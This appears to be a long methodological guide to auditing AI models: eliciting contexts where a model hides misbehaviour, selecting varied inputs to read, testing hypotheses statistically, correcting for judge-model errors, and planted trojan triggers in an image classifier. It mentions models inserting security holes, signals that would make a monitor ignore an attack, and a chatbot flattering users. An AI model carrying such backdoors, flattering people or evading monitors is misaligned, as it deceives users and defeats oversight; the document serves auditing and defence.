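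Even a common failure needs an explanation, because a model that fails to recognise a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and goes ahead. Anthropic's researchers compare nearby runs, among other evidence, to find out which happened.

### Eliciting bad contexts

The hardest case is a model that behaves well in every situation an auditor thinks to test but would behave badly in some other situation it could recognise. Irving and colleagues call the search for that situation "eliciting bad contexts". Given a context A in which the model is harmless, the task is to produce a related context B in which it would misbehave, for example by inserting a security hole into code. They assume that the model in some sense knows about B and would reveal it if it were honest.

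AISI lists this as an open problem and asks whether AI systems contain enough information to construct such contexts. A solution could supply training data that closely resembles real use, making good behaviour learned in training more likely to last after release. It could also help one model monitor another by finding the signals that would make the monitor ignore an attack.

Contexts that trigger a rare behaviour are hard to find, though an auditor can easily check a proposed one by running the model and reading the output. Irving and colleagues expect that finding one will require access to the model's internals. One idea is to disturb the model's activations on a single prompt until a hidden behaviour appears, which identifies a direction associated with that behaviour. The auditor could then search a large pool for natural inputs that activate this direction, or synthesise one. Irving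 and colleagues wrote in 2025 that none of these approaches worked yet.

The problem also lacks a precise definition, because context B should not be a jailbreak, an input crafted to defeat a model's safeguards. One commenter suggested looking for contexts after which the model keeps producing bad outputs instead of recovering. Another participant replied that a strong jailbreak could have the same effect on a model with no bad intentions, and that a definition probably has to restrict the inputs as well. AISI also asks how to measure how adversarial an input is, so that researchers can tell when a test is breaking a model's safeguards instead of revealing the model's own tendencies.

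## Choosing a small and varied set to read

Similar inputs usually get similar scores, so an auditor who reads only the highest-scoring inputs in a pool will often read many near-duplicates. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice about tax deadlines, and its logs contain 300 conversations on that topic. If these get the 300 highest scores, an auditor who has time to read 100 conversations will read only about tax deadlines, although five would have been enough to understand the problem. The auditor will miss a conversation about a dangerous drug dose that ranks 301st.

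The auditor therefore needs a way to score whole sets of inputs. If the auditor can read only *k* inputs, the task is to find the set of at most *k* inputs that covers the most. The methods below define "cover" in different ways.

### LIME's submodular pick

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define coverage by the properties that influence a classifier's predictions. Their program, LIME, explains one prediction at a time by deleting random words from a text, recording how the classifier's output changes, and fitting a linear formula to the results. The weights show how much each word influenced the prediction. One classifier sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion.

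A single explanation can't show how a classifier behaves in general, so the researchers added a procedure that picks a varied set of explained inputs:

1. Explain every input in the pool and enter the results in an importance matrix *W*. The entry *Wᵢⱼ* is the size of word *j*'s weight in the explanation of input *i*.
2. Give each word an overall importance, *Iⱼ* = √(Σᵢ *Wᵢⱼ*), which is higher if the word explains many predictions.
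3. Define the coverage *c*(*V*) of a set *V* as the total importance of all words that have a weight above zero for at least one input in *V*.
4. Start with an empty list and repeatedly add the input that raises the coverage most, until the list has *k* inputs.

The last step is a greedy algorithm, which always takes the best next item and never undoes a choice. For an audit of a language model, the columns of the matrix could be SAE features instead of words.

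The following example has a budget of two inputs and gives every feature an importance of 1:

| Input | Features it shows | Gain as the first pick | Gain after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | – |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 5, 6 | 2 | 2 |

Inputs A and B have the most features, and together they cover four. The greedy algorithm also starts with A, but then takes C because B would add nothing new, and so covers all six.

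### Why greedy choice works

Coverage has diminishing returns. As the list grows, the gain from adding a particular input can shrink but never increase. In symbols, if every input in *V* is also in a larger set *U*, then

*c*(*V* ∪ {*i*}) − *c*(*V*) ≥ *c*(*U* ∪ {*i*}) − *c*(*U*)

Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular, which is where the pick gets its name.

Checking every possible set is infeasible because there are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 inputs from 10,000. The greedy algorithm, however, is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Let OPT be the coverage of the best set of *k* inputs. Adding that whole set to the current list *V* would bring the coverage to at least OPT, so by diminishing returns at least one of its *k* inputs must add (OPT − *c*(*V*))/*k* or more by itself. The greedy pick adds at least as much.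 Each pick therefore closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap, and after *k* picks the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ × OPT. That factor is always below 1/*e*, which gives the 63% bound. For a budget of two, the guarantee is 75%.

The greedy algorithm can miss the best set. Suppose the pool consists of A and two other inputs, one that shows features 1, 2 and 5 and one that shows 3, 4 and 6. The algorithm starts with A and has five features after two picks, while the other two inputs together cover six.

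The guarantee applies only to the coverage function, which may not match what an auditor wants. If every weight in the matrix is 0 or 1, a word that matters in 10,000 inputs has an importance of 100, and a word that matters in one input has an importance of 1. An auditor looking for rare behaviours might do better to give all features the same importance. LIME's function also treats a feature as covered once one input shows it, but one example is rarely enough to recognise a pattern. Counting up to three examples of each feature fixes this, and the guarantee still holds because the returns still diminish.

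The pick also requires explaining every input in the pool. Without a graphics card, LIME took about ten minutes in 2016 to explain one prediction of an image network, so explaining 10,000 images would have taken about 69 days. SAE features take much less compute.

### Tests of LIME's pick

Ribeiro and colleagues first ran tests with simulated users. They added ten artificial features that were informative in the training data but not in the test data, then trained pairs of classifiers whose accuracy was almost equal on validation data but at least 5% apart on test data. The simulated user chose between the classifiers by distrusting any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations. Over 800 runs, when the user saw only a few inputs, it chose the better classifier much more often if the inputs were selected by submodular pick than if they were selected at random.

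The researchers then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which of two religion classifiers would work better in the real world. One was 94.0% accurate on the original posts but only 57.3% accurate on new web pages. The other, trained on posts with many of the misleading words removed, was 88.6% accurate on the original posts and 69.0% accurate on the new pages. Each participant saw six documents with up to six highlighted words each, and each condition had 100 participants. Participants chose the better classifier more often when the submodular pick selected the documents than when they were selected at random.

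In another experiment, people marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Over three rounds, participants removed an average of 200 words when they read documents chosen by the submodular pick and 157 when they read random documents. The submodular pick also led to more accurate classifiers.

These comparisons are convincing because participants saw the same kind of explanation either way and only the choice of documents differed. However, the faults were common. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and a selection method that favours common features is well suited to finding such a word. The experiments don't show whether the method would help with a fault that affects one document in 1,000.

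### Prototypes and criticisms

An auditor may want to see both what is typical of a pool and what the typical examples leave out. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, call the typical inputs prototypes and the poorly represented ones criticisms. Their method, MMD-critic, chooses prototypes that resemble the pool as a whole, as measured by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For *m* prototypes *z* and *n* inputs *x* in the pool,

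MMD² = (1/*m*²) Σ *s*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*) − (2/*mn*) Σ *s*(*zᵢ*, *xⱼ*) + (1/*n*²) Σ *s*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Here *s* is the similarity of two inputs, which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they get farther apart. The first sum is large if the prototypes resemble one another, and the second is large if the prototypes resemble the pool. The last sum doesn't depend on the choice of prototypes. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes the search, which starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the input that lowers the MMD most.

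MMD-critic then looks for places where the pool and the prototypes differ, using the witness function

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *s*(*x*, *xᵢ*) − (1/*m*) Σ *s*(*x*, *zⱼ*)

The criticisms are the inputs for which *f*(*x*) is farthest from zero, with an extra term that keeps them different from one another.

For example, suppose a pool of 1,000 messages covers three topics, and that *s* is 1 for two messages on the same topic and 0 otherwise. The best three prototypes are two messages about billing and one about passwords:

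| Topic | Share of the pool | Share of the prototypes | *f*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 60% | 67% | −0.07 |
| Passwords | 30% | 33% | −0.03 |
| Legal threats | 10% | 0% | +0.10 |

The first criticism is therefore a legal threat. With such a sharp measure of similarity, a message unlike any other in the pool would score only about 0.001, so criticisms are better for finding neglected groups than single unusual messages.

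In a pilot study, participants saw images from six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to assign a new image to one of the groups. Each person answered 21 questions, including three for practice:

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| The same number of random images | 55% | 1.31 |
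| A much larger set, with 100 images per species | 56% | 1.86 |

Studying more images took longer and helped no more than studying a few random ones. But the paper reports only four participants, and the researchers' slides list three. With so few, the difference between 87.5% and 75% could easily be due to chance. In his slides on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) also questioned the small number of participants.

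A later study did not confirm the benefit of criticisms. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), participants scored 53.2 with MMD-critic's prototypes alone and 50.6 with prototypes and criticisms. They scored highest, 57.1, with images chosen by how easily small changes could fool the classifier. The prototypes were images that the classifier still got right after ten rounds of changes, and the criticisms were images that it got wrong after one. These images worked better possibly because their selection depends on the classifier, while MMD-critic by itself describes only the data. An auditor who uses MMD-critic should compare inputs by the audited model's activations or replies. Otherwise, the selected inputs will show what is unusual about the data but nothing about the model.

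### Farthest-point selection

Another way to get variety is to keep choosing the input that is least like those already chosen. *Approximating k-Center via Farthest-First on δ-Covers* (2026) sets out the standard procedure, which comes from Gonzalez:

1. Choose any input.
2. For every other input, find the distance to the nearest chosen input.
3. Add the input for which this distance is largest, and repeat until the list has *k* inputs.

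The aim is to leave no input in the pool far from the list. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) notes that with the greedy procedure, the largest distance from any input to the list is at most twice the smallest possible. To see why, suppose some input is at distance *r* from the list. That input and the *k* chosen ones are then *k* + 1 inputs that all lie at least *r* apart. For any other list of *k* inputs, two of these *k* + 1 must have the same nearest member, which is at least *r*/2 from one of them.

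This method's weakness is that the farthest input is often an outlier, such as a corrupted file. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows what the method selected from a collection of photographs: aeroplanes against odd backgrounds, an overexposed sunset, and cars and birds half hidden by bushes and fences. The method chose representative photographs only after it had chosen many others. Hodoscope's density weighting is one remedy.

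To handle outliers, the 2017 paper on active learning also describes a version of the method that can leave a fixed number of inputs uncovered. *Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction* (2019) suggests drawing a few inputs at random from a group of the farthest ones, because most of a large enough group will not be outliers.

Greedy *k*-medoids minimises the average distance to the list instead of the largest one. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, compared it and farthest-point selection with random sampling over 50 repetitions, starting from 20 labelled inputs and adding between 8 and 128. On 2,000 images of handwritten digits, farthest-point selection left the pool farther from the list on average than random sampling did. *k*-medoids gave higher accuracy than random sampling on both image collections, under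 every distance measure tried, but made little difference on artificial data with overlapping classes.

Equilbey measured how well a classifier learned from the chosen inputs, but an auditor may have other priorities. Suppose 50 of 10,000 inputs form a tight cluster at a distance of 5 from the nearest chosen input. Adding one of them to the list lowers the average distance by about 0.025. If adding an input from a cluster of 5,000 instead brings each member of that cluster 0.1 closer to the list, the average falls by 0.05. *k*-medoids would therefore choose the input from the larger cluster, even though the small cluster might be the unintended behaviour. *k*-medoids is better for learning what is typical, while farthest-point selection reaches small groups sooner but fills some of the list with junk.

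### Important moments in an agent's behaviour

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, looked for the moments that best show people how an agent acts. Their agents played a version of Pac-Man and had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Such an agent can have a Q-value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for every action *a* in every situation, or state, *s*. The Q-value estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action and then continues as usual. The importance of a state is

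*I*(*s*) = maxₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

In an empty corridor, turning left might be worth 510 points and turning right 500, for an importance of 10. Next to a ghost, the values might be 520 and 40, for an importance of 480.

HIGHLIGHTS ran 50 simulated games and kept the five most important states. It showed each in a clip of 40 states so that viewers could see what led up to it and what followed. The top states were sometimes nearly identical, so the researchers also built HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares a new state with the most similar one in the summary and keeps whichever is more important. A less important state can then stay in the summary if nothing else resembles it.

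In the first experiment, 40 people watched clips of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better one. The pairs were drawn from three agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. If half of the choices were right with random clips, about 70% would be right with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game, which were particularly misleading because the best agent seemed to take more risks early on.

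A second experiment, with 48 people, compared both versions with random clips. The odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The only significant difference between the two versions was on the hardest pair of agents, where variety made the odds 4.2 times as high. Participants' confidence often didn't match their accuracy. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

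For an audit, the main problem is that importance is calculated from the agent's own estimates. If those estimates don't reflect the danger in a state, they are similar for every action, and the state scores close to zero. Language model agents usually have no Q-values. An auditor could instead restart the agent from one step with different actions and compare how the runs end, but this would take many runs for each step.

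*From Actions to Words* (2025) proposes written summaries of agents but still uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) consider separate summaries too limited for comparing two agents, so they summarise the agents' disagreements instead.

### Splitting the reading budget

The user studies of LIME, MMD-critic and HIGHLIGHTS did not involve language models. A recent test used a language model as the reader. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, searched for defects in 26.5 million Slovak web documents intended for training language models. They chose 300 documents in each of four ways and showed the start of each document to Claude Sonnet 5, which proposed rules for finding defective documents. A native speaker then labelled documents without knowing which rule had selected them:

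| How the researchers chose the 300 documents | Confirmed rules | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | Content farm, wrong language |
| Low confidence that the language is Slovak | 4 | Content farm, wrong language, adult tag farm |
| Language detectors disagree | 2 | Content farm, wrong language |
| At least 100 near-duplicates | 2 | Wrong language, injected advertising |

The content farm made up 5.3% of the collection, so a random 300 documents should include about 16 of its pages, enough to find it without a score. The adult tag farm, which turned up in the low-confidence sample, had only 1,717 pages, so a random 300 would include one about 2% of the time. The advertising turned up only among the near-duplicates. Dividing the reading among several scores therefore seems wiser than using only one, even if one looks best beforehand.

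None of these studies compares different ways of dividing a budget, so any split is a judgement. For a budget of 300 inputs, a reasonable start is 100 high-scoring inputs, 100 that cover the rest of the pool and 100 at random. The high-scoring inputs still need to be varied, so the auditor can pick them by running a greedy coverage algorithm on the top 1,000. The auditor should choose the inputs that cover the rest of the pool without using the score, since they are meant to catch what the score misses.

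The randomly chosen inputs protect against both a bad score and a bad embedding, and only they allow a simple estimate of how common a behaviour is. They also have diminishing returns. For a behaviour that appears in 1% of inputs, reading 100 random inputs gives a 63% chance of seeing it, and reading another 100 raises that only to 87%. If the first 30 high-scoring inputs contain no more of interest than 30 random ones, the auditor should replace most of the remaining high-scoring inputs with inputs chosen another way.

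If inputs differ greatly in length, the budget should be in minutes. Ranking inputs by coverage per minute can select a very poor set. Suppose the auditor has 60 minutes, one input shows one feature and takes a minute to read, and another shows 50 features and takes the full hour. The short input has the better ratio, but choosing it leaves too little time for the long one. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) points to a modified greedy algorithm that keeps the 63% guarantee when reading times differ.

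### Choosing the next input after reading the last one

An auditor can also decide what to read next in light of what the previous inputs revealed. The search for confident errors in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* does this with a formula. After one reading from each group, the program goes to the group with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average value of what the group has produced so far, where an error counts as 1 minus a charge for the reader's time. The other is a bonus for groups with few readings, which in simplified form is

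√(2 ln *N* / *Nᵢ*)

where *N* is the total number of inputs read and *Nᵢ* is the number from group *i*. Suppose the auditor has read 40 inputs and ignores the cost of reading. A group with three errors in ten readings scores 0.30 + 0.86 = 1.16. A group with no errors in three readings scores 0 + 1.57, so it comes next, because three readings are too few to dismiss it. The full rule also gives older results less weight, since each error the auditor finds leaves fewer in the group.

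A rule that rewards only the number of errors can keep selecting the same kind of failure. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to the average distance from all test inputs to the nearest confident error found so far. The penalty falls most when a new error lies far from the earlier ones. The reward for each error rises with the model's confidence *c*. It is ln(1/(1 − *c*)), which is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

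The guarantee for greedy choice extends to choices that adapt to earlier results. According to *Connect the Dots* (2026), a program that always takes the step with the largest expected gain, given the results so far, reaches at least 63% of the expected coverage of the best adaptive strategy. The guarantee requires good estimates of the gains, which an auditor seldom has at the start. If the total budget is known, *Approximating Opaque Top-k Queries* (2025) suggests taking risks on uncertain groups early and choosing safer ones later.

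Šuppa and colleagues also tested adaptive reading. In three runs, an agent based on the same model chose its own documents, again with a limit of 300:

| | Documents read | Confirmed rules | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, run 1 | 197 | 2 | $2.21 |
| Agent, run 2 | 180 | 3 | $2.84 |
| Agent, run 3 | 173 | 3 | $2.45 |
| Best fixed sample | 300 | 4 | $1.03 |

The best fixed sample led to more confirmed rules than any agent run, for less than half the cost. The agent read fewer documents per confirmed rule, 69 compared with 120 for the four fixed samples together. But it could read whole documents and run free searches over the entire collection, so the difference may come from its tools rather than from adapting. Only the agent's rules for keyword-stuffed adult spam passed the check, although a fixed sample of the documents with the most profanity would have contained that spam. The comparison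 used three runs and one annotator, so a larger test could change the result, but this one gives no reason to assume that adaptive reading is better.

Adaptive reading makes the most sense when failures cluster, each input is slow to read and the auditor can judge it reliably. But it also makes it easier for the auditor to pursue a favourite idea. A practical compromise is to fix the random part of the list before reading anything, read the rest in batches of 20 or 30, and choose each new batch after discussing the last. Several people can then read in parallel, which they couldn't do if each choice depended on the previous input.

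## Testing a pattern found in the selected inputs

An auditor who has read the selected inputs will usually have a hypothesis, such as "the chatbot flatters people who mention their job". The inputs that suggested the hypothesis can't confirm it, because the program picked them for being extreme, and some inputs are extreme only by luck.

Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 20% of its replies, whatever the prompt. A program collects five replies to each of 10,000 prompts and ranks the prompts by how many of the replies are flattering. By chance alone, about 67 prompts will have four or five flattering replies. An auditor who reads the top 50 will see flattery in at least 80% of the replies, and will probably find a feature that many of these prompts share, even though it has no effect on flattery. If the auditor collected new replies to the same 50 prompts, the rate would fall back to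 about 20%.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error circular analysis, or "double dipping", because the researcher uses the same data to choose what to test and to test it. Even a clear pattern can mislead, as it misled the participants who drew false conclusions from coherent slices of misclassified photographs.

### False alarms in a large search

The more features a program searches, the more differences it finds by chance. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 features. Suppose an auditor uses it to compare two sets of documents that don't really differ, and tests each feature with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The auditor should expect about 3,277 false alarms (65,536 × 0.05).

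The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.05 / 65,536, or about 0.00000076, and the chance of any false alarm in the whole search is at most 5%. But the correction makes real differences harder to detect. If each set has 1,000 documents and a feature is active in about 10% of them, a difference has to be about 2.6 percentage points to pass the ordinary test and about 6.6 points to pass the corrected one.

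False-discovery control is less strict. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the reported features to a chosen level *q*. The standard version is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the *m* features. This is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two sets don't really differ.
2. Sort the features from the smallest p-value to the largest.
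3. Find the last position *k* at which the p-value is no more than *qk*/*m*.
4. Report the first *k* features.

With *q* = 10%, the feature ranked 100th passes if its p-value is at most 0.00015, which is 200 times the Bonferroni threshold. If the auditor reports 100 features, about ten may be false alarms. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses another procedure with the same aim, comparing each feature with an artificial copy that has no link to the outcome. With the expected share of false alarms limited to 10%, the procedure kept 129 of 512 features that might be related to sentiment, so about 13 of the 129 could be false alarms.

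A difference between two sets can pass a fixed cutoff by chance. Jiang and colleagues counted a hypothesis as valid if a judge model found the property more often in the expected set by more than 1 percentage point. If 20% of documents have some property and an auditor draws two random sets of 1,000, the first set's rate will exceed the second's by more than 1 point about 29% of the time. Their main finding about Grok-4, a gap of 46 points, is far too large to be chance, but a gap just over the cutoff is very weak evidence for a hypothesis.

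An auditor can avoid most of the correction for multiple comparisons by using the large search only to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses on other inputs. With ten hypotheses, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 divided by ten, or 0.005.

### Four steps for testing a hypothesis

1. Write the hypothesis down before looking at new data. Include which inputs it covers, what counts as the behaviour, and what result would refute it.
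2. Test it on fresh inputs, which played no part in the search.
3. Look for inputs that should show the behaviour and don't.
4. Change the supposed cause in an input, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output changes.

Writing the hypothesis down prevents the auditor from adjusting it to fit the result. Without a written record, an auditor who finds that the chatbot does not flatter nurses may be tempted to decide that the hypothesis was only ever about managers.

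The easiest way to get fresh inputs is to set aside part of the pool before the search begins. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features using 7,063 prompts and measured the features' effects on another 1,755. Kempf and colleagues likewise scored their hypotheses about model differences on 500 new prompts. An auditor who revises a hypothesis after seeing the results needs another fresh set to test the revised version.

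Ordinary test data may contain very few counterexamples, so looking for them is a separate step. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. Each description already had a score for how well it predicted the neuron's activations on ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. For each of 300 descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1, the researchers generated sentences containing words that fit the description and searched a large collection for text that activated the neuron.

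On average, only 64% of the words that fit a neuron's description activated it, and only 50% of the text that activated it fit the description. One neuron that supposedly responds to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

Huang and colleagues explain how a faulty description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description says "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1 in 1,000 texts contains "2001", five random texts will include one only about 0.5% of the time, so the score will almost never reflect the mistake. An auditor who tests "2001" will find the mistake immediately.

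### Changing the supposed cause

Fresh inputs can confirm that flattery is more common when people mention their job, but not that the job is the reason. Perhaps those people are also more likely to ask for feedback on their own work, and the chatbot flatters anyone who does that. To find out, the auditor can take 100 fresh prompts that mention a job, delete only the mention, and compare the replies:

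| Replies that flatter the user | Pairs of prompts |
|---|---|
| Both | 10 |
| Only the reply to the original | 30 |
| Only the reply to the edited version | 5 |
| Neither | 55 |

The 65 pairs with the same result provide no evidence either way. If the job made no difference, the other 35 would split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 5 in the expected direction would happen about once in 90,000 tests. The auditor should also delete an unrelated detail of similar length from the same prompts, to check whether any deletion changes the replies.

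To test whether a feature inside the network is the cause, the auditor has to change the feature itself. Guo and colleagues show that the association between a feature and an output generally can't determine how changing the feature will affect the output. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Switching off the feature ranked first by association barely changed this probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They picked this example after seeing their results, so it proves little by itself, but the overall results are consistent with it. When switching off a feature had any effect, predictions from association got the direction right in 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in activations, got it right in 91% to 97%.

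### Estimating how common the behaviour is

A list of high-scoring inputs makes a behaviour look more common than it is, but an auditor can correct for this if the list also includes a random sample of the rest. Suppose a pool has 10,000 inputs. The auditor reads the 100 with the highest scores and 100 drawn at random from the other 9,900:

| Part of the pool | Inputs | Inputs read | Show the behaviour | Estimated total |
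|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| The rest | 9,900 | 100 | 1 | 99 |

The naive rate is 21 out of 200, or 10.5%. The weighted estimate counts each case as 1 divided by its probability of being on the reading list. The 20 high-scoring cases were certain to be on the list, so each counts once. The other case had a probability of 100/9,900, so it counts 99 times. The weighted estimate is therefore (20 + 99) / 10,000, or 1.19%. An input that the auditor picked on a hunch has no known probability of being selected, so it can't be weighted this way.

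This estimate is very uncertain because 99 of the 119 estimated cases come from a single input. If the random sample had missed that input, the estimate would be 0.20%, and with one more case it would be 2.18%. The 95% confidence interval for one case in 100 is 0.03% to 5.4%, so the rate for the whole pool could be between about 0.2% and 5.6%. If the auditor read 1,000 of the remaining inputs and found ten cases, the estimate would still be 1.19%, but the range would narrow to 0.7% to 2.0%.

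The same weighting works for replies to a single prompt. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that reliably estimating the probability of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies may take about a million ordinary replies. Importance sampling instead draws replies from a proposal model and weights each by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the audited model's probability of writing that reply and *q* is the proposal model's.

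In the earlier example with two bad replies, the weights are 0.0008/0.5 = 0.0016 and 0.0002/0.5 = 0.0004, and their average is 0.001, the true probability. Angell and colleagues use this weighting to reduce the number of samples they need, but the estimate omits any kind of bad reply that the proposal model never writes.

### What a clean result shows

If 300 inputs drawn at random from a pool contain no cases of a behaviour, the auditor can be 95% confident that it appears in less than about 1% of the pool. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of inputs. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

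Finding no cases in 300 selected inputs doesn't put an upper bound on how common they are in the pool. For example, the 300 inputs on which a classifier is least certain can't include a confident error, even if every other input in the pool causes one. With the three-way split suggested earlier, only the 100 random inputs give a bound, which is about 3% if they contain no cases.

The bound also assumes that the reader recognises every case. If the reader notices only half of them, finding none in 300 random inputs gives an upper bound of about 2% on the rate instead of 1%.

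### Errors by language-model judges

Testing a hypothesis can require checking thousands of outputs for the behaviour, so auditors often use a judge model. False alarms cause the most trouble when the behaviour is rare. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on the safety of models that accept audio, compares a judge with human annotators on 500 responses. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe responses (1.6%) and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones (13.7%). In all 43, the tested model had refused the request and then added harmless information on the same topic.

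If an auditor runs this judge on 10,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe, it will flag about 98 of the unsafe responses and about 1,356 of the safe ones. The measured rate of unsafe responses will be 14.5% instead of 1%, and only about 1 in 15 flagged responses will be unsafe.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction:

true rate = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

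Here *r* is the share of outputs that the judge flags, *f* is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, and *s* is the share of bad outputs that it catches. In the example, (0.1454 − 0.1369) / (0.9839 − 0.1369) gives 1%. But the estimate of *f* comes from 314 safe responses and is accurate only to within about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 5%. The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new outputs as on the ones people labelled. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot replies. For all seven, using a given number of human labels directly would give a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge.

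Some judges do well on narrow questions. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports that 91% of the positive verdicts from four judges were correct and that they caught 86% of the true cases, although people checked only 15 items per judge. The choice of model also matters a lot. Anthropic compared 11 judge models with human scores on 40 transcripts from Bloom, its tool for generating tests of a behaviour. The rank correlation was 0.86 for the best judge and 0.23 for the worst.

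A judge can also appear to detect faults that its input doesn't reveal. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, into correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When told to check every step, the same model flagged all the faults of these four kinds and none of 100 correct runs. Testing a judge on matched pairs like these is a good way to check whether it responds to the behaviour or to something else in the transcript.

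The correction fails if the judge reports nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent whose automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model noted suspected bugs in 125. But its scoring form had no category for errors in the cart or the order confirmation, and the pass-or-fail result didn't use its scores. An auditor should therefore read some of a judge's written comments as well as its verdicts.

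Using two judges helps less than their agreement suggests. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judges agreed on 93.6% of an agent's runs. People labelled a small set of runs, chosen mostly for their difficulty, and disagreed with the judges on 5 of the 23 runs where the judges agreed with each other. The judges' error rate is probably lower on ordinary runs.

For some behaviours, a simple program can check the judge. When Kempf and colleagues tested whether a preview version of Gemini used more tables, the judge found a difference in 11.4% of the new prompts, close to the 13-point increase in the direct count of tables. No such count exists for flattery or dangerous advice, and they consider manual checks essential for any hypothesis with serious consequences.

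## Measuring whether the selected inputs help an auditor

Testing a hypothesis shows whether an auditor found something real, but not how much the auditor missed. Nobody has a full list of a real model's unintended behaviours, so researchers can't calculate what share of them a selection method reveals. They therefore test methods on planted behaviours, where they can count misses as well as finds.

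### What to count

Studies of selection methods count the faults found, the inputs read before the first find, the correct hypotheses or the time spent. These measures can favour different methods. Suppose a model has five planted faults, and an auditor reads 100 inputs chosen by each of two methods:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the first faulty input | 3rd | 20th |
| Faults found | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
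| Correct hypotheses | 1 of 2 | 4 of 12 |
| Hours, including tests of the hypotheses | 3 | 9 |

Method A finds its first fault sooner and wastes less effort on wrong hypotheses. But an auditor who has to decide whether a company can release the model needs method B, which also takes less time per fault (2.25 hours rather than 3). Finding the first fault quickly matters most when one example is enough to act on, as with the loophole that Hodoscope revealed in Commit0.

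Counting the inputs that come before the first important one, as was done for Hodoscope, doesn't measure whether a reader would recognise that input. Counting the correct hypotheses that readers form takes this into account, but readers differ, as they did in the study of image slices by Johnson and colleagues.

### Planted triggers in an image classifier

An early benchmark used trojans, which are planted links between a trigger in the input and a wrong output. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 of them in a classifier of photographs, four of each kind:

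| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley emoji leads to the answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| A texture applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin leads to "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| An object already in the photograph | A fork leads to "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

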